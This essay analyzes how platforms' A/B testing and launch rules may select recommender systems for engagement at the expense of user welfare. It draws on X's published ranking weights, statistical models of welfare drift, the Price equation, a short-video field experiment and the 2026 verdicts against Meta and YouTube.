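# A/B Testing in Recommender Systems as Undirected Selection for Engagement

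## How platforms use experiments to decide what to ship

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video, or the products on a shopping page. Companies change these systems constantly and rely heavily on A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to either the current product or a changed one and compares how the two groups behave. The method comes from controlled experiments in medicine and psychology, but here the subjects are ordinary users of a live product, most of whom never learn that they took part.

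### How a feed gets its order

Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded actions on items, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to describe because the company published much of its ranking code in 2023 and again in 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version and set out its steps. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model thins the pool. A larger neural network then estimates, for each post that remains, the probability that this particular user will reply to it, repost it, like it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

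score = (weight of reply × probability of reply) + (weight of repost × probability of repost) + (weight of like × probability of like) + …

In 2023 X's ranking formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In a hypothetical example, the model gives a holiday photo a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, for a score of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. It gives a complaint about cyclists a 3% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 1.8% of a reply, for a score of 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.243 = 0.263, so the complaint ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply cut to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the photo now scores 0.120 and the complaint 0.110, so the photo ranks first even though the model's predictions are the same. With these predictions, the complaint ranks first only if the reply weight is above 6.25.

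Some predictions count against a post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen actions that the January 2026 code predicts, including negative ones such as blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. By the August release, the model was predicting about sixty things, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code. A report then had a weight of −234. The weights multiply the estimated probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post already has, so the circulated claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that their estimated probability is always tiny, and it would never affect the order of posts without a huge weight.

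X then makes a few adjustments to the sum. For example, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. But the core calculation has stayed the same in both releases, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted probabilities.

Li and Gao distinguish forecasting how likely a user is to reply from deciding how much a reply is worth next to a like. The company can check its forecasts against what users do, but the worth of a reply is a judgment that no amount of data on replies can settle. A company could in principle look for the weights that bring the most users back over the long run, but nobody knows how to find them reliably. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 18 people from industry and academia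 who met for a day to pool what they knew. Finding the best weights by experiment would take many large, long tests, so companies can explore only a small fraction of the possibilities. Estimating them from past data gives more precise but biased answers, because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the data don't capture. So teams change one thing, test it, and keep it or drop it.

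### One change, from idea to launch

In an invented example, a social app has 40 million daily users and a ranking formula like X's. An engineer on the feed team notices that people who write comments come back more often, and proposes raising the weight on predicted comments from 5 to 6. The correlation is weak evidence that commenting brings people back, since people with free time both comment more and come back more. But the idea is plausible. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally thought that effortful engagement does more to bring users back than a quick tap.

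*A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviews 141 studies and divides the practice into design, execution and evaluation. In the design phase, the team writes down its hypothesis, which users it will enroll, how long the test will run and which metrics it will collect. It also needs a launch rule for deciding, based on the result, whether to ship the change. Suppose the rule is to ship if the average number of days users were active went up and one protected metric, the share of users who reported no posts during the week, did not go down.

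Software picks two million users at random and gives half of them the new weight. It usually assigns the groups with a fixed calculation on the account number, so each person stays in the same group all week. X's public code similarly sorts pairs of viewer and post into 100 stable buckets. Neither group sees a notice, but the feeds in the group with the new weight contain somewhat more posts that draw arguments, congratulations and corrections.

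After seven days the team compares the averages. Two groups will almost always differ slightly even when the product is identical for both, so the team uses the standard error to estimate how large a difference chance alone would typically produce. The standard error of a difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of the two groups' s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the metric across users and n is the number of users in the group. Days active have a standard deviation of 2.4 in this example, so with a million users in each group the standard error is about 0.0034 days. By convention, a difference of about twice the standard error or more is "significant", meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

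| Average per user over the week | Old weight | New weight | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments written | 1.20 | 1.26 | +0.06 | 0.0085 |
| Days active | 4.200 | 4.209 | +0.009 | 0.0034 |
| Likes given | 14.00 | 13.90 | −0.10 | 0.042 |
| Share of users who reported no post | 98.00% | 97.99% | −0.01 points | 0.02 points |

Days active rose by 2.7 standard errors, so the change passes. The gain is 0.2%, or about 86,000 more users of this app on an average day, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22,000 to 149,000. A smaller company with 10,000 users in each group would have a standard error ten times larger and could not distinguish the same gain from chance.

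The protected metric fell by half a standard error. In practice, a metric counts as not having fallen if the test can't detect a drop, though a real drop of 0.04 points would also fit these numbers. Likes fell by a detectable amount, which blocks the launch only if the company put likes on its protected list. Two companies could therefore get the same results and ship different products. The table also doesn't describe the posts that moved up the feed, so the team would have to look at them to find out whether they were, for example, mostly complaints about cyclists.

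In real tests, the simple formula can be wrong because one person's visits resemble each other and many metrics are ratios, such as clicks per view. Hesterberg and Knight (2024), in *Power Analysis for Experiments with Clustered Data, Ratio Metrics, and Regression*, explain how to calculate standard errors in such cases, either beforehand to decide how many users to enroll or afterwards to judge the result. Real tests also track far more than four metrics. Meta's *Improving experiment precision with machine learning* (2021) mentions 48 that the company's experiments commonly monitor. If a change had no effect, two or three of those 48 would still look significant on average, which is a good reason to settle the launch rule before seeing the results.

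X made a similar change in July 2026, when it altered its formula to favor mutuals, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reported a boost for mutuals' posts and remarked that it seemed like something X should not have needed to fix. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a boost for replies. The code, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains it, is closer to Hutchinson's account. One extra term in the formula raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the author of an original post is a mutual, so a mutual's post gets a large lift only if the model predicts that the viewer is likely to reply.

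### Four meanings of "maximizes engagement"

Critics often say that platforms maximize engagement, and companies often deny it. Both can be right because a company has objectives at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish topline, holdback, launch and value function objectives. The table gives them plainer names.

| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
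| Company goals | What the whole company, or a large team, tries to achieve | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts | A quarter or a year |
| Team goals, against a holdout group | Whether a team's launches added up to anything | Change in daily active users, views and quality | 6 to 12 months |
| Launch metrics | Whether one change ships | Change in clicks, views and quality | 1 to 2 weeks |
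| Ranking weights | The order of one user's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Each time the feed loads |

Companies typically aim to increase daily active users, which is a measure of retention (how many people keep coming back) rather than of engagement in the strict sense. An executive can therefore honestly say that the company does not try to maximize clicks or comments, even though its software sorts every feed by the predicted chance of clicks and comments. As a description of the company's goal, "maximizes engagement" means that the company wants more people to use the product on more days.

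To score a team against its goal, a company needs a holdout group, a set of users who go without a given set of launched changes for months or years. Suppose the invented app withholds all of the feed team's launches from 1% of users from January to June. In July it compares them with everyone else, and the difference is the team's score for the half-year. This difference may not equal the sum of the gains from the separate tests, since the effects of changes can overlap or wear off. "Maximizes engagement" here means that employees have a target, and perhaps a performance review, that depends on this score.

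Platforms use A/B tests to filter proposed changes. A proposal that raises the chosen metric in a one- or two-week test gets through, and one that doesn't is usually dropped. This process can select for more comments even if nobody wants them for their own sake. Long-term goals enter only through proxy metrics, which stand in for goals that a short test cannot measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard problem as predicting a ranking change's effect on daily active users six months later, using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. The people consulted for the paper mostly thought that the short- and long-term effects go in the same direction.

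The word "maximizes" is literally true only at the level of ranking weights, where the software scores each post for one person at one moment and puts the highest first. The score does not account for whether that person will be glad the next day to have seen the post. Even at this level, engagement is rarely the whole formula. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms also give substantial weight to quality signals, which are scores not based on engagement, such as a clickbait rating, and that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms.

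The levels also change at different speeds. A company may keep the same headline goal for years while its ranking weights change every few weeks. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked one such weight in X's public code, the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested". It went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. These figures are one person's reading of the code. The penalty grew by exactly 10% in both the September and October steps, and by 5% in the December step. This looks like someone adjusting the weight and checking the results, though the code alone cannot confirm that.

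### How many tests, and how long

The best current figures on scale come from Sigerson and colleagues, who published them in August 2026 after a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000, and Meta hundreds of thousands. Running 25,000 a year means starting about 68 every day.

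Tests usually last from three days to three months. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The length depends on how often people use the product. A social network may collect enough data in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. At least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or more, including a Facebook experiment on notifications that lasted over a year. Tests this long are rare because they tie up users whom other teams want for their own tests and delay the decision on whether to ship.

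These numbers count tests rather than launches, and many tests have nothing to do with a feed. Quin and colleagues found that algorithms, visual elements and workflows were among the main subjects of A/B testing. The workshop participants also agreed that test results are only one of several inputs to a launch decision, which often depends on benefits and drawbacks that the metrics leave out. Most of the participants run such experiments for a living, so they are well placed to know how the process works but have some reason to describe it as sensible. Still, if a company ran 100,000 tests a year and only one in a hundred led to a ranking change, its feed would change about 1,000 times a year.

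### What the product becomes

Platforms review changes to a recommender system one at a time. Each change has an author, a hypothesis and a table of results, and it ships because a metric rose over a week or two. The question is whether years of launching changes this way moved products toward attention capture, which is use that a product gains without leaving its users correspondingly better off, and whether this happened faster than researchers and regulators could describe it. One view is that the behavior was selected, because keeping whatever raised the metrics also changed things the metrics did not measure, and small gains add up even when nobody intends the total. Another is that the companies chose it, because people with authority picked the metrics, learned what kinds of changes raised them and kept using them. A third is that the process mostly served users, who came back because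 the product had improved for them, while quality signals and long holdouts caught many of the changes that had not improved it.

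## The case that the product was selected, not designed

The claim that platforms selected their products' behavior rather than designing it is modeled on evolutionary biology. Selection needs a supply of variants and a rule that keeps some and discards the rest. On a platform, the variants are the changes that teams propose, and the launch rule determines which ones stay. Changes that ship persist because they become part of the current product, which every later proposal has to beat. After a thousand launches, the feed consists largely of changes that once raised a metric for a week or two.

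A/B testing can shape a product without anyone wanting the result. Teams propose changes for all sorts of reasons, many of them good, and they are bad at predicting which will succeed. Kohavi (2012), an account of surprising experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, quotes a tester who after five years guessed the outcome of a test correctly about 33% of the time, roughly the score from picking at random among "better", "worse" and "no difference". If people can't predict how a change will affect the metric they are trying to raise, they are unlikely to predict how it will affect things they don't measure.

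Animal breeding is probably a closer comparison than evolution in the wild, because somebody sets the goal. A breeder who keeps only the cows that give the most milk also changes traits genetically linked to milk yield, including ones nobody records.

### What "undirected" covers

People direct much of this process by choosing the launch metric, the protected metrics, the threshold and which proposals to test. The term "undirected" applies only to side effects. A side effect can be called undirected if the company would have launched the same change even had the effect gone the other way.

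When the team at the invented app raised the weight on predicted comments from 5 to 6, the new feed contained more posts that draw arguments and more that draw congratulations. If it had contained only the extra congratulations, with the same effect on days active, the table of results would have looked the same and the team would have shipped the same change. The team therefore raised the weight without anyone deciding that users should see more arguments.

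This definition does not settle who is to blame. An executive who keeps a metric for years after learning of its side effects has arguably chosen those effects too, and the view that the companies chose the outcome rests largely on that point. The definition also does not fit cases where a reviewer looks at the posts that moved up and vetoes the launch, which can happen because test results are only one input to the decision. The selection view is therefore most convincing for side effects too small or too scattered for a reviewer to notice.

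### A bug that passed the test

Large side effects are easier to study, and a bug in a Bing experiment produced a famous one by showing some users very poor search results. Bing judged its progress by its share of searches and by revenue, and both improved. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, according to Kohavi, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, according to a passage quoted on Linden's blog (2012). People tend to search again when their first search fails, and advertisements look more useful beside bad results, so people clicked on those instead.

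Under a launch rule based on those two metrics, Microsoft would have shipped the bug. Its staff recognized it as a bug because the results were so obviously bad. A longer test would probably also have exposed it. In an experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, researchers degraded Bing's results on purpose. Users at first worked harder to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

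Linden, who worked at Amazon, recalls that its pop-up ads won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue. Finding the error took that long even though it was costing Amazon money, which gave the company a reason to look for it.

Both cases involved effects big enough for somebody to notice eventually. The selection view is mainly about changes with effects a hundred times smaller. Anecdotes are little use for studying those, so we need to know what happens on average when a company makes the same kind of decision repeatedly.

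### The average launch

Suppose each proposed change has a true effect on engagement and a true effect on user welfare, meaning how well off the product leaves people by their own considered judgment or by measured wellbeing. Across all proposals, both effects average zero. Let r be the correlation between the two effects. It is positive if changes that raise engagement also tend to raise welfare, and negative if they tend to lower welfare.

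The company's test gives a measured gain in engagement, which is the change's true effect plus noise from randomly assigning users to groups. The company can't observe the true effect itself. It ships the change if the measured gain exceeds a threshold, and it does not measure welfare.

Now consider all the changes that have some particular true effect on engagement. If the two effects are related in a straight line, the average welfare effect of those changes is

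r × (spread of welfare effects ÷ spread of engagement effects) × engagement effect

where "spread" means standard deviation. The noise in the test makes no difference to this. A lucky sample of users can make a change look better than it is, but can't make it any better or worse for the people who will live with it. So the same relation holds on average for the changes that ship:

average welfare effect per launch = r × (spread of welfare effects ÷ spread of engagement effects) × average true engagement gain per launch

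The last factor is positive for any launch rule that works, and the two spreads are positive by definition. The average launch therefore changes welfare in proportion to r, raising it if r is positive and lowering it if r is negative. The company's threshold and the size of its tests affect how fast welfare changes, but not the direction.

To get numbers, one more formula is needed. If the effects and the noise follow normal distributions, then

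average true engagement gain per launch = spread of true effects × (spread of true effects ÷ spread of measured gains) × λ

Here λ is the average of a standard normal variable over values above the threshold, which is expressed in standard deviations of the measured gain. A stricter threshold means a larger λ and fewer launches, with a larger average gain per launch.

Researchers at Netflix derived essentially the same result for a different purpose. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a company gains on a long-term goal, such as keeping subscribers, if it launches whatever raises a short-term proxy metric. The expected gain is proportional to the covariance of the true effects on the two metrics, which is r multiplied by both spreads. Requiring a statistically significant result only multiplies the gain by a constant.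 The same algebra works for any quantity a launch might affect, whether or not the company cares about it, so welfare can replace the long-term goal.

The straight line is an assumption that could be wrong. Perhaps modest gains in engagement mostly come from better posts, while the largest come from compulsive use. In that case the effect on welfare would depend on how strict the threshold is, and r alone would not determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

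### A thousand tests

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Engagement is measured in percent, and welfare as a percentage of some agreed score, such as users' ratings of whether their time in the app was well spent. Both true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical proposal moves either one by about a tenth of a percent. The test's standard error is also 0.1, and the company ships when the measured engagement gain exceeds 0.196, the conventional 1.96 standard errors.

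Measured gains then have a standard deviation of 0.141, the square root of 0.1² + 0.1². The threshold is 1.39 of those standard deviations, and about 8.3% of proposals exceed it, so the company launches about 83 out of 1,000 tested. For this threshold λ is 1.84, so the average launched change has a measured gain of 0.26 and a true gain of 0.13. If the effects add up, engagement rises by about 10.8%.

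| After 1,000 tests and about 83 launches | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total true change in engagement | +10.8 | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| Average welfare change per launch | −0.026 | 0 | +0.026 |
| Total welfare change, on average | −2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Launches that lower welfare | about 50 | about 41 | about 33 |

With a correlation as weak as −0.2, engagement effects would account for only 4% of the variation in welfare effects, and 33 of the 83 launches would still leave users better off. Someone who reviewed the launches one by one would therefore have trouble finding anything wrong with the process.

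A single test would not reveal the problem either. Even if the company measured welfare as precisely as engagement, the average loss per launch, 0.026, would be about a quarter of one test's standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small, a test would need a standard error of about 0.009, which takes about 116 times as many users. If an ordinary test enrolls a million people in each group, the larger one would need 116 million in each, but the invented app has 40 million daily users.

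Yet over many launches the loss becomes much larger than chance variation. Even if r were zero, chance would move total welfare by about 0.9 in either direction over 83 launches. That random part grows with the square root of the number of launches, while the part due to r grows in direct proportion. After 10,000 tests at r = −0.2, welfare would be down by about 22, give or take 3, if the effects kept adding. In the selection view, "drift" means this steady movement in one direction, not the random drift of population genetics.

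Larger tests would speed up this process. If the company quadrupled the size of its tests, halving the standard error, and kept the same rule of 1.96 standard errors, it would launch about 190 changes instead of 83. Engagement would rise by about 24 and welfare would fall by about 4.9. The company would make better decisions by its own measure, but users would lose more than twice as much as with the smaller tests. If r were +0.2, users would instead gain more than twice as much.

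Two things could weaken the negative case considerably. First, well-meaning teams may propose changes that help users on average, even before selection. An average benefit of 0.026 per proposal would cancel the whole loss at r = −0.2. Second, the company could put welfare on its protected list. If it measured welfare as precisely as engagement, with unrelated noise, and blocked any launch where welfare fell significantly, it would block about nine of the 83 launches and cut the loss from 2.2 to about 0.8. This protection depends on the sample size. If only one user in a hundred answered the welfare question, the standard error would be ten times larger, so the rule would block about two launches, more or less at random, and the loss would still be about 2.

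People who accept every step of this argument can still disagree about whether platforms harmed their users, because they may disagree about the sign of r. Years of launches under the same rule would have moved the product toward attention capture if r was negative and improved it if r was positive.

### Why the launches look better than they are

The launched changes in the example had an average measured gain of 0.26 and an average true gain of 0.13, so half of the apparent improvement was luck. This is the winner's curse, in which changes that a company picks because they measured well tend to have true effects smaller than their measured effects.

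The measured gains of launched changes are too high on average because a proposal can exceed the threshold by being good, lucky or both. Proposals with bad luck mostly fail, so the ones that ship have had good luck on average. In the example, three or four of the 83 launched changes lower engagement. A manager who adds up the measured gains of all 83 will report a rise of 21.6, when the real figure is 10.8. Chou and colleagues point out that running more tests of the same size does not help, because this only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

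The exact factor of two comes from setting the noise equal to the spread of true effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains that the overstatement grows with the noise and the strictness of the threshold, and shrinks when the true effects are large. It is therefore worst for a mature product, where most remaining improvements are tiny. The paper compares the original and repeat results of 167 experiments that Meta ran twice, testing the same change on a new sample. Taking the first result at face value gave an average error of 1.28 thousandths. Pulling each estimate toward zero, more strongly when the test was noisy and less strongly when the result was extreme, cut the error by about 21%, to 1.01 thousandths.

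Companies can also use this kind of correction to choose a better launch rule, which amounts to selecting among methods of selection. Chou and colleagues compared three rules on 123 past Netflix tests, many of which changed the recommendation algorithm. To avoid the winner's curse, they split the users in each test, picked the winner with one part and measured its gain in the other. They estimated that a new rule would have raised the total gain on Netflix's long-term metric by 33%. The evidence was not overwhelming, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted it.

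The winner's curse reduces how much drift the selection view can claim, but it does not change the direction of that drift. Adding up the effects reported in launch announcements overestimates how far a feed has drifted, both in engagement and in whatever changed with it.

### Finding the sign of r

Because r describes changes to a product and not people, surveys that ask whether heavy users of an app are happier than light users are weak evidence about r. For the same reason, frequent commenters' habit of coming back is weak evidence that commenting brings people back. Chou and colleagues make the same point about clickbait. People who click a lot may well be the ones who keep their subscriptions, but adding clickbait to the product won't make anyone stay.

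If a company records a welfare score in every test and estimates r by directly comparing the measured effects on the two metrics across its archive, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose that, within each test, people who use the app more tend to rate it higher, with a correlation of 0.3. If the treatment group happens to contain a few more enthusiasts, both metrics will rise even if the change under test did nothing. In the worked example with r at −0.2, this shared noise would push the correlation between the measured effects up to about +0.05. Adding up the measured welfare effects of the 83 launches would give a gain of about 1.1, when the true total is a loss of 2.2.

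Sigerson and colleagues describe what happens when analysts randomly reshuffle which users in past experiments count as treated, so that no experiment has any effect. A plot of one metric's measured effects against another's will still show a strong relationship, caused entirely by noise.

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing the noise. For each user, it multiplies that user's outcomes by the average effect calculated from everyone else in the same test. The change under test influences both factors, but one person's luck has no influence on the others, so that luck averages out over many users. Thousands of weak tests together can then reveal a relationship that no single one could, whereas the bias in the ordinary calculation remains however many tests a company adds. The method's original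 purpose was to find good proxies for Netflix's long-term metrics. Any platform that asked its test users about their welfare could use it to estimate r and then do the calculation above with real numbers.

The practitioners at the industry workshop did not take up that question. Their paper concerns the long-term effect of one change at a time, and Sigerson and colleagues state that they do not cover ways of estimating the combined effect of many changes, such as everything done to a recommender system over six months. That is a reasonable limit for a one-day workshop. But the selection view is about that combined effect, so the participants' general confidence that short tests show the right direction of long-term effects does not answer it. They were also comparing short-term engagement with long-term business metrics, and a company can be right about both while knowing nothing about r.

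The example adds the effects of launches together as if they were independent. Both the Meta and the Netflix researchers make this assumption for small changes to different parts of a product, but it is less safe for a series of changes to one feed. Three launches that each add a reminder to come back probably won't have three times the effect of one. The true totals could well be smaller than 10.8 and 2.2, and they might not shrink in the same proportion.

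### The Price equation

Biologists have a general formula for this kind of reasoning. George Price published it in 1970, and he meant it to apply to selection of any sort, not only to genes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. For any trait,

change in average trait = covariance(fitness, trait) ÷ average fitness + average(fitness × change in trait) ÷ average fitness

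Fitness is how much each member of the old population contributes to the new one. The covariance term is the part of the trait's change between populations that comes from selection, and the other term is the part that comes from everything else.

The formula applies directly to the launch process. The old population is the 1,000 proposals, and the new one is the 83 launched changes. The trait is a proposal's true effect on welfare. Fitness is 1 for a proposal that ships and 0 for one that doesn't, so average fitness is 0.083. At r = −0.2, the covariance between shipping and welfare is about −0.0022, and dividing by 0.083 gives −0.026, the same average loss per launch as before. The remaining term covers any difference between a change's effect during the test and its effect afterward in the live product. The effect might differ because the novelty has worn off, for example, or because another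 launch has altered the feed around it.

Critics of the equation, including the biologist Martin Nowak, have called it a mathematical tautology. One group compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you have to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank says he was the first to call it a tautology, and he doesn't mind the word. He thinks an exact restatement can still show which quantities matter, much as splitting a total variance into its parts does. He also grants that the equation in its general form describes one step of change and can't follow a population through many rounds without further assumptions.

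The Price equation identifies what someone would have to measure to find out whether recommender systems got worse, and it separates selection from what happens to a change after launch. It is not evidence that they got worse. Multiplying one year's result by ten would not give a reliable estimate for a decade, because the supply of proposals changes as a product matures, and r may change too.

### Retraining without a launch

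Engagement shapes a feed through the ranking model's retraining as well as through launch approvals. Users react to posts the model helped choose, and their reactions become data for its next round of training. This loop needs no proposals or approval, and it produces no table of results for anyone to review. People chose the model's target and the weights on each prediction, but not the particular shifts in what it shows.

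The two loops interfere with each other. Sigerson and colleagues note that a model trained on data from both ordinary use and experiments will keep changing even if nobody is working on it. Separating the data doesn't fully solve this, because the model in the test may then behave differently from the one the company launches. An A/B test therefore measures the effect of a change before the retraining loop has fully responded to it.

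A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how much that response may matter. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a spring 2022 campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, generally under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. About 18% of these users got a reminder during the week, compared with 2% of the others.

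The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the bonus, and total use rose by 2.18%. These figures are averages over the whole group, including the large majority who never received a reminder. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

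People who never opened the app at night showed no change, which suggests that the comparison was sound. Over the following eight weeks, gaming videos' share of recommendations was about 3.9% higher for treated users than for the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment generally gained the most.

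Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the software had rarely shown celebrity clips to some people who would have enjoyed them, so before the campaign it had little data on whether those people liked them. The bonus forced a trial of the clips, and people watched them. The model then updated on their behavior, which made the feed harder to stop watching.

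However, the researchers infer the retraining from changes in the feeds and did not observe the model's updates, and some details fit the account only loosely. The share of celebrity entertainment was only about 0.6% higher in the later weeks, a much smaller increase than gaming's. If the account is right, effects should also be stronger among people whose feeds already had a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers can't fully rule out that friendly messages from famous people made users fonder of the app in general, although time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change, which counts against that explanation.

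If Luo and colleagues' reading is right, the experiment is a clear case of undirected change, because the sleep reminder increased viewing when its stated purpose was the opposite. An ordinary launch rule based on time in the app would also have approved the reminder. Its effect on users' welfare is less certain, since Luo and colleagues did not measure wellbeing and regard the new recommendations as a better match to people's tastes. The platform had called late-night use unhealthy when it announced the campaign, but the extra viewing may have been worth the lost sleep to some viewers.

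In the Price equation, all this falls under the remaining term, the part that selection among proposals does not explain. It also shows how a small intervention can have disproportionately large effects, because the bonus altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos the platform serves an average user in a day.

### Proxies that get worse with use

So far r has been a fixed number, but there is a general argument that it should fall over time. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) claim in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that whenever people reward or select by an imperfect stand-in for a goal, the pressure tends to make the stand-in a worse approximation of that goal. They call this proxy failure and collect examples from neuroscience, economics and ecology. One of the more familiar is teaching to the test, which raises scores but makes them a worse measure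 of education. They treat Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as one of several names for proxy failure.

Early in a platform's life, many changes might both raise engagement and help users, such as faster loading, removing duplicate posts, and search that finds the right person. Teams would ship these first and eventually run out. A growing share of the remaining proposals that raise engagement would then do so without helping users, for example by sending alerts that contain nothing useful. The correlation between engagement and user benefit across proposals would start out positive and fall toward zero or below it, even if nobody changed the launch rule. A company whose early launches served its users could therefore be launching changes that don't help them a decade later.

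The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen or how far it would go. John and colleagues say that proxy failure is often only partial. Companies can also replace a metric, and they have a strong incentive to do so when it stops predicting their own success. One participant in the industry workshop gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that people who are active on day seven are also active on day 60. The team could then send a notification every seven days, which would raise day-seven activity but stop it from predicting day-60 activity. Eventually someone would notice that long-term activity was lower than expected, and the company would have to find a better proxy. If the harm were to users' welfare instead, the company might never see it in its own numbers.

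The notification example also fits poorly with the idea of blind variation. The tester who guessed right a third of the time was presumably not aiming at a loophole, but a team that schedules its notifications for day seven knows exactly why they will win the test, even if it gives no thought to how they affect the people who receive them.

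## The case that the companies chose it

Plaintiffs, state attorneys general and several former employees argue that the companies knew what they were doing, as did the team that timed its notifications to win a test. In their account, executives set targets for growth and time spent, received internal research on harm, and kept going. Linda Singer, a lawyer for New Mexico, argued that Meta intended its systems to get children to engage and spend time on them, and PBS quotes her calling this a "choice that Meta made". On this view, "nobody designed it" is an excuse, because people who keep a process running after learning what it does are responsible for the result.

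A company chose an effect only if someone with authority knew about it, had an alternative, and rejected that alternative. The 2026 trials produced a lot of evidence about authority and knowledge. The evidence about alternatives, and what the company would have lost by adopting them, comes mainly from Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

### What the courts decided

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent toward Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and joined Instagram before its minimum age of 13. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that jurors found, by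 ten votes to two, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. In early June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7. YouTube filed its own six days later.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The jurors counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. Their instructions were to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The case was about what Meta had told the public, so the verdict is only indirect evidence about how the product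 came to be the way it is.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered the design itself in a second phase, without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) states that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", partly in ways that harm teenagers.

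In that sentence, "knowingly" applies to engagement. Biedscheid found that Meta built features to raise engagement and that those features harm teenagers, which is different from finding that anyone at Meta wanted the harm. Negligence doesn't require that anyone wanted harm either, since it means a failure to take reasonable care. Punitive damages require more, but California law counts conscious disregard for other people's safety as malice.

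New Mexico's nuisance statute covers "knowingly creating, performing or maintaining" something harmful. Because the statute includes "maintaining," a company that never meant to build a harmful product could still fall under it if it learned the product was harmful and kept it running.

### Targets and warnings

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in a deposition quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had set goals for the time teenagers spent on the platform, and he called time spent "one of the major engagement goals". He said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time users spent by 12% the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026).

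The evidence about later targets is more ambiguous. A 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram included a projected increase in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The Daily Journal reports that Lanier compared this list with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he gave the Instagram team no goals for time spent. Zuckerberg answered that milestones are not goals. According to KQ2, he said, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

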